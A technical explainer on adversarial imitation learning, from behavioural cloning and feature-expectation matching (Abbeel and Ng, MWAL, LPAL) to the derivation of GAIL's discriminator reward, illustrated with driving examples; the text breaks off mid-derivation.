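# Learned and hand-specified rewards in adversarial imitation learning

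## Learning from demonstrations when no reward is given

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. In adversarial imitation learning, one family of these methods, the agent practises against a reward, a numerical score for behaviour. The training procedure keeps adjusting the reward so that the expert scores well and the agent scores badly. Ideally, training ends when no adjustment can separate the expert's score from the agent's. In the first of these methods, from 2004, the reward was a weighted sum of quantities that a person had picked beforehand. In a later line of methods, from 2016 onward, the reward comes from a neural network that learns which quantities to use during training.

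Take a car on a road. At each moment the car is in some *state*: its position in the lane, its heading, its speed, the distance to the car in front. The driver chooses an *action*, here a turn of the wheel and a pressure on the pedals, and the car moves into a new state. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. In symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each pair of state and action, say +1 for every moment in the middle of the lane and −1 for every moment near the edge. The *return* of a drive is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

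$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where that may be difficult. A driver wants to arrive soon, keep a distance, stay in lane and avoid braking hard, but few drivers could say how many metres of following distance they would give up to arrive a minute sooner, even though they know how to drive. A *demonstration* is a recording of the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took. Imitation learning uses a set of demonstrations in place of the reward.

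### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which applies supervised learning to recorded state-action pairs. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the state, without a reward or any interaction with the environment during training.

Behavioral cloning trains on states the expert visited, but the states the learner will meet depend on its own actions. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from the edge. A cloned policy that drifts slightly reaches states with few examples, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can make the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the cloned policy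 errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step on the expert's states, and the task lasts $T$ steps. The first error can occur at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each, and can lead to errors at all the remaining steps, which gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$. With one error per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, independent errors would average 0.1 per task, while the bound allows 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, noted that some problems reach this rate of growth. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who remains available during training, unlike the methods compared in the following sections.

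Later theory has qualified the result that a cloned policy's shortfall in reward, relative to the expert, grows quadratically with the length of the task. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) traced part of this growth to the training loss and its analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. With this loss, the shortfall grows only linearly with task length if the expert is deterministic, the same rule applies at every step, and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. If the total reward also has a fixed limit that doesn't depend on task length, the shortfall does not grow with length at all.

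*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as steering angles are, a learner's error in execution can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for smooth, deterministic experts in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. It is compatible with the earlier result, which relies on reproducing the expert's choice exactly most of the time, because that is feasible for a chess move but not for a real-valued angle. The exponential result applies to learners that are smooth and simple, and the paper suggests ways to avoid it, including policies that commit to several actions at a time.

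In robotics, behavioural cloning often uses action chunking, in which the policy predicts a run of future actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before taking another. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since the technique's introduction has used it. On a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as the chunked policy or better. This result challenges the usual explanation that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Acting on older observations reduces compounding error, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute a further benefit of chunking to its resemblance to an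 ensemble of policies with different delays. Behavioural cloning in 2026 is therefore a much stronger rival to adversarial methods than the basic 2010 version.

### Finding a reward that explains the expert

The alternative, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) put it in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, is to ask why the expert acts in a certain way. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores better than other behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every policy, including the expert's, equally good. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward.

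Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, gave the standard argument for learning a reward first, which is that a reward ranks whole trajectories, so the learner avoids the compounding errors that come from copying single actions. But the lower bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner has no further contact with the environment. A reward helps the car recover from the edge of the lane because, during training, the car goes to the edge, gets a low reward there, and tries something else.

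To compare expert and learner over whole trajectories, it helps to count where each spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p_2(s,a) + \dots,$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The sum is the expected number of visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. The expected return follows from it directly. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its reward; multiplying by $\gamma^t$, adding over all steps and collecting the terms for each pair gives

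$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the occupancies add up to 10, and sort all state-action pairs into "middle of the lane" and "near the edge". With a reward of +1 in the middle and −1 near the edge, an expert with occupancies of 9.5 and 0.5 has an expected return of 9, and a learner with 7 and 3 has an expected return of 4. The gap of 5 depends on the reward, and would be 10 with rewards of +2 and −2. If the occupancies were equal, the gap would be zero for any rewards assigned to these two groups. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also use the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Matching the expert's occupancy everywhere therefore means reproducing the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits.

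### The shared objective

The main methods, old and new, are versions of one game. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathcal{R}$ for the *reward class*, the set of rewards from which an adversary may choose. The adversary picks the reward that makes the expert look best relative to the learner, and the learner picks the policy that makes this largest gap as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

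Ho and colleagues state the game in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and show that the earlier algorithms fit it. The size of the rewards must be limited, or the adversary could increase any gap indefinitely by scaling them up. Some methods build the limit into $\mathcal{R}$, others subtract a penalty that depends on $r$, and several add a bonus for randomness in the policy. The methods also differ in how they search for the policy, but the main difference is the choice of $\mathcal{R}$.

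If the expert's true reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, the learner's shortfall on it cannot exceed the largest gap, so a small gap guarantees good performance. If the true reward is outside $\mathcal{R}$, this guarantee no longer holds. For example, if $\mathcal{R}$ contains only rewards for speed, a car that travels along the hard shoulder at the expert's speed closes the gap completely. Enlarging $\mathcal{R}$ removes that loophole, but demonstrations cover a tiny part of all possible states, so a reward free to take any value at any pair could penalise the car for every position missing from the recordings.

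In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) showed how the game limits compounding error. If the learner solves it to within $\epsilon$ per step, its shortfall over $T$ steps grows at most in proportion to $\epsilon T$. A comparable game that uses only the expert's recorded states, as behavioural cloning does, allows growth in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$. In their cliff example, an adversary that scores the learner's own trajectories can penalise both the wrong turn and each later step at the bottom, so the measured gap cannot stay small if the learner spends many steps there. However, an error of $\epsilon$ is harder to achieve in this game, and the learner has to practise in the environment to measure it.

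### What was specified by hand

The distinction between learned and hand-specified rewards combines three questions: who chooses the reward's features, who sets their weights, and whether the reward keeps changing while the policy trains. A *feature* is a measured quantity, such as speed or distance to the lane's edge, and its weight is how much it counts in the reward. The answers to the three questions can vary independently, as four kinds of reward show.

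| Reward | Choice of features | Setting of weights | Changes while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hand-written reward | A person | A person | No |
| Feature matching, from 2004 | A person | The algorithm, from demonstrations | Yes |
| GAIL, from 2016 | A neural network, in training | The same network | Yes |
| D2-Imitation | A neural network, in training | The same network | No |

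Even the oldest imitation methods in the table fit the weights to the demonstrations. Their features were listed by hand, and that list set the boundary of $\mathcal{R}$. For example, the adversary could give lane position a large or small weight only if someone had included it in the list. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) replaces the list with a neural network classifier. D2-Imitation, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, trains such a classifier once, on expert and random behaviour, and then freezes it. Comparing GAIL with a fixed hand-written reward thus changes all three answers at once, so one cannot tell from a difference in performance which of them mattered.

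### The discriminator

The classifier comes from work on generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. The discriminator learns to label real and generated samples correctly, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator mislabels. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs the density of real data at a point divided by the combined density of real and generated data. When the generator matches the data distribution exactly, that ratio is one half everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

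In adversarial imitation learning, the policy takes the generator's place, and the samples are state-action pairs. An image generator can follow the discriminator's gradient directly. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the policy in GAIL instead receives the discriminator's output as a reward and improves by reinforcement learning.

Throughout, $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the *expert*. A common reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which rises as behaviour looks more like the expert's. With the occupancies from the lane example, the ideal $D$ is 9.5/16.5, or about 0.58, in the middle of the lane and 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, near the edge, so the reward encourages the learner to move towards the middle. Papers define $D$ differently. Ho and Ermon let $D$ be the probability that the pair came from the learner, as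 does InfoGAIL, a later extension of GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues use one convention in the training objective and the other in the reward. Replacing $D$ with $1 - D$ converts one convention to the other.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Methods that practise are either on-policy or off-policy. An *on-policy* method learns only from the current policy's experience and discards it after the update. An *off-policy* method stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly, although the older entries come from policies that behaved differently from the current one.

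"Efficient" has two meanings in imitation learning. A method has *demonstration efficiency* if it needs few expert recordings, and *interaction efficiency* if it needs few steps of its own practice. Behavioural cloning needs no practice, but it can need many recordings. By contrast, Kostrikov and colleagues report that the original, on-policy form of GAIL could learn most of a standard set of simulated control tasks from as few as 200 expert transitions, taken from four trajectories, but needed as many as 25 million steps of practice. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is 29 days of nonstop driving. The off-policy variant that they introduced cut the practice by a factor of about ten on average.

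## Matching hand-chosen features, 2004 to 2016

The first reward class in this line of work was a weighted sum. Abbeel and Ng assumed that a designer can list $k$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that the expert's unknown reward adds them up with unknown weights:

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

The bound on the length of $w$ is what limits the size of the rewards in this class. Because the reward is a sum, the return is one too. Write

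$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, \phi(s,a)$$

for the policy's *feature expectations*. This is a list of $k$ numbers, each of them the discounted total of one feature that the policy collects on average. The expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every reward in the class, however differently they behave.

Under a given $w$, the expert leads the learner by $w \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi))$. A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The adversary therefore does best with a $w$ of length 1 that points straight along the difference:

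$$\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\big) = \|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\|_2, \qquad w^* = \frac{\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)}{\|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\pi)\|_2}.$$

The worst-case gap is the Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers, and the learner tries to bring its list close to the expert's. This is usually called feature expectation matching. If the features depend only on the state, the method doesn't need the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still studies this setting, and gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not what the driver did.

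### What a short list of features lets through

Suppose an expert always drives at 60 km/h, while a learner spends half its time at 40 and half at 80. Both average 60. If speed is the only feature, the gap is zero, and training stops with a learner that never once drives at the expert's speed. Squared speed, as a second feature, exposes the difference: it averages 3,600 for the expert and (1,600 + 6,400)/2 = 4,000 for the learner. (These are averages per step. Discounted totals multiply both by the same constant.)

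Whether the first outcome is a failure depends on what the expert wanted. If the true reward is proportional to speed, the learner earns exactly as much as the expert. If the true reward is $-(v-60)^2$, the expert loses nothing and the learner loses 400 at every step. This second reward expands to $-v^2 + 120v - 3600$. The constant is the same for every policy, so up to scale the reward belongs to the class only if the features include squared speed.

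For this class, the guarantee given earlier covers any true reward that is a weighted sum of the listed features, with weights inside the limit. The learner's shortfall on such a reward is at most the distance between its feature expectations and the expert's. The guarantee does not ensure that the learner resembles the expert in any other respect.

Matching two features forces the learner to copy the expert in this example only because the expert's speed never varies. The average of squared speed minus the square of average speed is the variance, so a learner that matches both averages must also hold a constant 60. If the expert instead drives half the time at 50 and half at 70, the averages become 60 and 3,700. A learner that drives at 60 for three quarters of the time, and at 40 and 80 for an eighth each, matches both. If the true reward penalises speeds above 75, this learner is penalised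 on one step in eight, while the expert is never penalised.

Abbeel and Ng note that if the true reward lies slightly outside the class, the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error the best weighted sum makes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.01 per step can move the expert's return by up to 0.1 in one direction and the learner's by up to 0.1 in the other. The speed-only list has a much larger error, because no multiple of $v$ resembles a penalty for leaving 60 in either direction.

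### Alternating between rewards and policies

To close the gap, Abbeel and Ng keep a growing list of policies, which starts with an arbitrary one. They estimate the expert's feature expectations from the recordings and then repeat three steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin.
2. If that margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
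3. Otherwise, run reinforcement learning to completion on the resulting reward, and add the optimal policy to the list.

The first step solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest margin between two groups of points, and here one group contains only the expert. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a running mixture of the earlier policies and sets the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's.

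The speed example shows how the projection method works. The car can hold any speed $v$ up to 100 km/h, and the scaled features are $v/100$ and $(v/100)^2$. The expert is at (0.60, 0.36) and the learner at (0.60, 0.40), so the weights are (0, −0.04). These weights reward only low squared speed, so the optimal policy is to park. The mixture closest to the expert now follows the original policy on 97% of drives and parks on the other 3%, which cuts the distance from 0.040 to 0.033. The next weights, about (0.018, −0.028), make a steady 33 km/h optimal, and the loop continues.

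An agent using such a mixture draws one policy at the start of a drive and follows it to the end. Its averages over many drives can match the expert's even though no single drive looks like the expert's. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a person could instead inspect the policies and pick one. At least one policy on the final list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward, and the person needs to inspect no more than $k+1$ of them, where $k$ is the number of features. The third step takes the most computation because it solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, and the bound on the number of rounds grows roughly as $k \log k$.

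### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer to any lane or onto the verge on either side. Of the 15 features they chose, five recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where a distance of zero meant a collision. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) to "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). The loop ran for 30 rounds per style, and they selected a policy by inspection.

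Nobody had written down a true reward for these driving styles, so the evidence consists of videos and comparisons of feature values. The nice demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learner 60.4%, and collisions were at or near zero for both. For the nasty driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. Lane use matched less closely, since the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%.

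The weights are easy to interpret. In the nice style, a collision had a weight of −0.077 and the right lane +0.032; in the nasty style, a collision had +0.234. Abbeel and Ng call such values intuitive but add that their theory guarantees nothing about them, and the weights can mislead. In the "middle lane" style, the demonstrator never left the middle lane, yet the weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. Nothing in the demonstration suggests that the right lane is worse. The weights have to separate the expert from earlier policies, which had presumably strayed to the right more often.

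The list also has the kind of gap shown in the speed example. Abbeel and Ng mention "not changing lanes too often" among the things drivers care about, but none of the 15 features records a lane change. A car that weaves between lanes could still match the nice driver's features, including the share of time spent in each lane.

### Only the worst feature matters

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, kept the weighted sum and changed the limit on the weights. None may be negative, and together they add up to 1, which makes the reward a *convex combination* of the features. Let $d_i = \mu_i(\pi_E) - \mu_i(\pi)$ be the expert's lead on feature $i$. The gap is then a weighted average of the leads, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry:

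$$\max_{w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1}\; \sum_i w_i d_i = \max_i d_i.$$

The adversary reaches this value by putting all the weight on the learner's worst feature, the one where the expert's lead is largest. With leads of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the gap is 0.5. The Euclidean distance for the same numbers is 0.55, because it also counts the −0.2, where the learner has more of the feature than the expert.

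Requiring non-negative weights lets the learner surpass the expert. More of any feature is then never worse, so the learner has no reason to copy an expert who collects too little. However, the designer must know the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad, so "distance from the verge" and "closeness to the verge" are no longer interchangeable. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature roughly doubles the list and returns the learner to matching the expert.

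Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it solves a full reinforcement learning problem for the current reward, then lowers the relative weight of features on which the learner did well compared with the expert and raises the others. The result is again a mixture of policies. With $k$ features, the number of rounds grows with $\log k$, while the earlier method's bound grows with $k \log k$. For 1,000 features, the earlier bound is about 1,000 times larger, ignoring constants.

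In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection method reproduced this behavior, while MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. But MWAL produced the same results without any demonstrations. The three features (speed, absence of collisions and staying on the road) already encoded good driving, so MWAL's improvement over the bad expert came more from the choice of features than from imitation.

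Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the repeated reinforcement learning. Their method, LPAL, treats the occupancies $\rho(s,a)$ themselves as the unknowns and solves one linear program:

$$\max_{B,\,\rho}\; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_i(\pi_E) \;\text{ for every } i.$$

$B$ is the learner's lead over the expert on the feature where that lead is smallest. Further constraints ensure that some policy could produce these occupancies. No occupancy can be negative, and visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives a single policy rather than a mixture. On a 48-by-48 grid with a feature for every cell, LPAL took 11 seconds to get within 5% of the expert's performance, while the fastest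 version of MWAL took 1,128 seconds.

LPAL did worse in a driving test where each expert was optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. For the expert who only avoided collisions, Syed and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of true weights and found average returns of 6.32 for the expert, 7.26 for LPAL and 8.76 for MWAL. They describe this as a failure to break ties. No policy can beat the expert on the feature where the expert is optimal, so the best possible value of $B$ is zero. Many policies reach zero, and the program may return any of them.

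Both methods need a model of how the environment responds to actions. LPAL also needs a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot handle a car with continuous position and speed unless someone first divides both into a finite number of cells.

### Gradient steps in place of the inner loop

Ho and colleagues made the same reward classes usable with neural network policies in continuous environments. They compute the best weights for the current policy with the closed formula for $w^*$, improve the policy by one small step on the resulting reward, and repeat. This avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem for each reward. It is valid gradient descent on the worst-case gap, because the gradient of the maximum gap over rewards equals the gradient of the gap under the reward that attains the maximum.

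In the speed example, the first reward again favours low squared speed. The full loop parks the car, whereas a gradient step only slows the learner a little. Its average speed then falls below 60, and the next weights include a reward for speed.

The basic version, IM-REINFORCE, runs the policy, computes the weights, estimates the gradient from those same runs and takes a step. Its gradient estimates are very noisy. IM-TRPO adds a limit on how much the action probabilities can change in one update. The limit comes from trust region policy optimisation, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm. The best weights change as the policy changes within an update, so IM-TRPO recomputes them at every internal step from the same recorded runs. An iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, with no statistically significant difference from ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. The gradient approach guarantees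 only a local optimum.

Ho and colleagues measured how close IM-REINFORCE's local optima come to the global optimum, which LPAL finds, on 64-by-64 grids with the convex class. IM-REINFORCE reached at least 98% of LPAL's performance. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took an average of 10. The comparison used exact gradients from a known model, so it provides little evidence about learning from practice.

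A harder test, which did involve practice, had an agent move through a plane of coloured targets, catching some and avoiding others. It had 5, 10 or 20 sensors, which gave the policy 27, 52 or 102 inputs. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning on a known cost, a weighted sum of control effort and contact with targets, and the imitator's reward used exactly those features. From 25 recordings of 500 steps each, IM-TRPO imitated almost perfectly at all three sizes, while IM-REINFORCE did much worse. The result shows that the policy search works with many inputs, but not how well the method works when the choice of features is doubtful, because the experiment was set up so that the imitator's class of costs included the true one.

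The highway experiment addresses that question more directly because its experts were people. Levine and Koltun had recorded 13-second drives for *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) in three styles: an aggressive driver who cuts in front of other cars, an evasive one who drives fast but keeps clear of them, and a tailgater. Their features were speed, deviation from the lane centre, and smooth bumps around the front, back and sides of other cars. Ho and colleagues used quadratic features derived from these for the reward. The policy received 610 numbers as input, mainly simulated rangefinder readings, and was trained for 500 iterations of 20,000 steps, or 10 million steps per style. The times in the table are seconds spent within two car lengths of another car.

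| Style | Measure | Human | Levine and Koltun's method | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Average speed (km/h) | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| | Time behind (s) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| | Time in front (s) | 16.7 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Evasive | Average speed (km/h) | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| | Time behind (s) | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| | Time in front (s) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Tailgater | Average speed (km/h) | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
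| | Time behind (s) | 99.5 | 111.0 | 71.4 |
| | Time in front (s) | 7.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues judged that the learned driving resembled the demonstrations both qualitatively and quantitatively. That judgment is generous for the evasive style, because the learner kept its distance about as well as the human but drove at 110 km/h instead of 150, missing half of what defined the style. The three styles do remain distinct, with the tailgating policy spending far longer behind other cars than the other two.

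The cause of the missing 40 km/h is hard to determine because Levine and Koltun's method differs from IM-TRPO in at least three ways. It had the full state of the road, a complete model of the car's dynamics, and a reward that was a nonlinear function of the features. If speed, one of the original features, survived in the derived ones, the adversary could detect the shortfall. The policy may then have got stuck in a local optimum, or speed may have had little weight in the Euclidean distance, which depends on the units the designer picks. In the speed example without scaling, a discrepancy of 400 in squared speed outweighs one of 10 in speed, purely because squares are larger numbers.

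### What the designer has to supply

A designer who wants the guarantee must therefore know in advance a set of features that can be weighted and summed to give the true reward. The designer must also choose sensible scales for the features and, for the convex class, know their signs. Syed and colleagues treat the number of features as a measure of this knowledge. With one feature, the reward is known and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the class can express any reward, but matching features means matching the whole occupancy measure, which takes many more demonstrations. Ho and Ermon concluded that the feature sets used in practice are usually too restrictive for faithful imitation unless they are designed very carefully, so they replaced them with a neural network in GAIL.

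Roboticists still use weighted sums of features, and recent work is mostly about correcting the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) distinguishes three faults: a relevant feature is missing, an irrelevant one is present, or a feature has the wrong scope, such as "distance to the laptop" when the person meant all electronics. A language model edits the list after a spoken correction like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In simulated navigation, a baseline that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow.

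Even with a complete list of features, a robot can learn the wrong reward if the demonstrations are careless. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been busy keeping the cup upright, and the recordings fit both explanations. The paper's method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations, treats high variation as a sign of uncertainty, and has the robot ask for new demonstrations that attend to that feature. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these questions led to better estimates of the reward than random ones did. The robot can ask about the distance to the laptop only if that distance is a named feature in its reward.

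The other advantage of the weighted sum is that the adversary can choose its weights without training. It calculates the best possible weights from the recorded averages with one subtraction and one division, so the learner never trains against a partly fitted reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) kept this formula but used a neural network to learn the features, arguing that a designer without privileged information generally cannot ensure that a fixed list of features can represent the expert's reward.

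## GAIL: a neural network classifier as the reward

Ho and colleagues ended their paper on gradient steps by comparing the policy to the generator in a generative adversarial network and the cost function to its adversary. They suggested that a class of costs large enough to distinguish any two occupancy measures could make exact imitation possible. Ho and Ermon built such a method, GAIL, the same year. It keeps the policy search of IM-TRPO but changes the reward. They derived the new reward by asking what policy results from learning a reward from demonstrations and then training a policy on it.

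### Learning a reward, then a policy

The expected return is $\rho_\pi \cdot r = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The policy's *causal entropy* $H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger when the policy's choices are more random. The reward may be any function that assigns a number to each state-action pair, but each function $r$ incurs a penalty $\psi(r)$. This *regulariser* stops the adversary from fitting an arbitrary reward to a few recordings.

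The first stage, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of the best alternative policy, after the charge:

$$\tilde r = \arg\max_r \Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\cdot r \;-\; \max_\pi\big(\rho_\pi \cdot r + H(\pi)\big) \;-\; \psi(r)\Big].$$

The second stage, reinforcement learning, finds the policy that maximises $\rho_\pi \cdot \tilde r + H(\pi)$. Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards in both stages, which reverses the signs.

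Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negative, so the first stage solves

$$\max_r \min_\pi \Big[(\rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi)\cdot r - H(\pi) - \psi(r)\Big].$$

The next step is to swap the maximum and the minimum. This is valid here, though not in general, if the unknown is the occupancy measure rather than the policy. The return is linear in the occupancies, the valid occupancies form a convex set, and the entropy is strictly concave in them. If $\psi$ is convex, the expression in brackets is then convex in the occupancies and concave in the reward, so by a minimax theorem the order makes no difference. Strict concavity also ensures that only one policy is optimal for $\tilde r$, so the policy from the second stage must be the one that solves the swapped problem.

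Once the policy minimisation is on the outside, the inner problem is to find the best reward for a fixed policy. Its value depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures:

$$\psi^*(x) = \max_r \big[x \cdot r - \psi(r)\big], \qquad x = \rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi.$$

Mathematicians call $\psi^*$ the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which no single reward need attain.) The two stages together therefore give

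$$\tilde\pi = \arg\min_\pi \Big[\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E} - \rho_\pi) - H(\pi)\Big].$$

Choosing a penalty on rewards thus amounts to choosing a measure of distance between occupancies. Suppose the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards. In the lane example, the expert's occupancies were 9.5 in the middle and 0.5 near the edge, and the learner's were 7 and 3, so the differences are 2.5 and −2.5. The best reward in each place equals the difference there, and $\psi^*$ is half the sum of the squared differences, or 6.25. An algorithm can minimise such a distance directly. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, although Ho and Ermon's experiments include tasks where these sets are infinite.

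### Three choices of charge

If $\psi$ is constant, it assigns every reward the same penalty. Wherever the learner's and expert's occupancies differ, the adversary can scale up the reward without limit, so $\psi^*$ is infinite unless the learner matches the expert at every state-action pair. Exact matching would be ideal if we knew the expert's behavior perfectly. But with a few hundred recorded pairs in a large environment, almost every recorded occupancy is zero, so exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting any pair that isn't in the recordings. It would also impose a separate constraint for every pair.

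The hand-specified feature classes correspond to a penalty of zero for rewards inside $\mathcal{R}$ and infinity for all others. The conjugate is then the largest gap in expected reward between the expert and the learner over $\mathcal{R}$, which gives the game of the earlier methods with an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon use this to explain why feature matching can fail to imitate the expert. It encodes the expert's behaviour as a weighted sum of the listed features, and a policy trained on that encoding cannot recover what the encoding lost.

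Their own regulariser accepts any reward that is positive everywhere and charges for it according to the rewards it gives the expert:

$$\psi_{GA}(r) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\, g\big(r(s,a)\big), \qquad g(r) = r - \log\big(1 - e^{-r}\big).$$

The penalty per visit is lowest, at about 1.39, for a reward of $\log 2$, or 0.69. It rises to 4.6 for a reward of 0.01, because a reward function that gives the expert almost no reward explains its behavior poorly. It also rises slowly for large rewards, reaching 5.0 at a reward of 5, and this keeps the adversary from inflating rewards.

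The adversary faces no penalty on state-action pairs the expert never visits, so its best choice there is to push the reward down towards zero, the lower limit. A learner that strays from the expert's recordings therefore loses reward, whereas under the constant penalty any mismatch was infinitely bad.

### From the charge to a classifier

The reason for this odd-looking function $g$ appears on substituting it into the conjugate. The problem separates into one maximisation per state-action pair, and the terms $\rho_{\pi_E} r$ cancel:

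$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\max_{r>0}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log\big(1-e^{-r}\big) - \rho_\pi\, r\Big].$$

Now define $D = 1 - e^{-r}$. As $r$ runs from zero to infinity, $D$ runs from 0 to 1, and $-r$ equals $\log(1-D)$. The expression becomes

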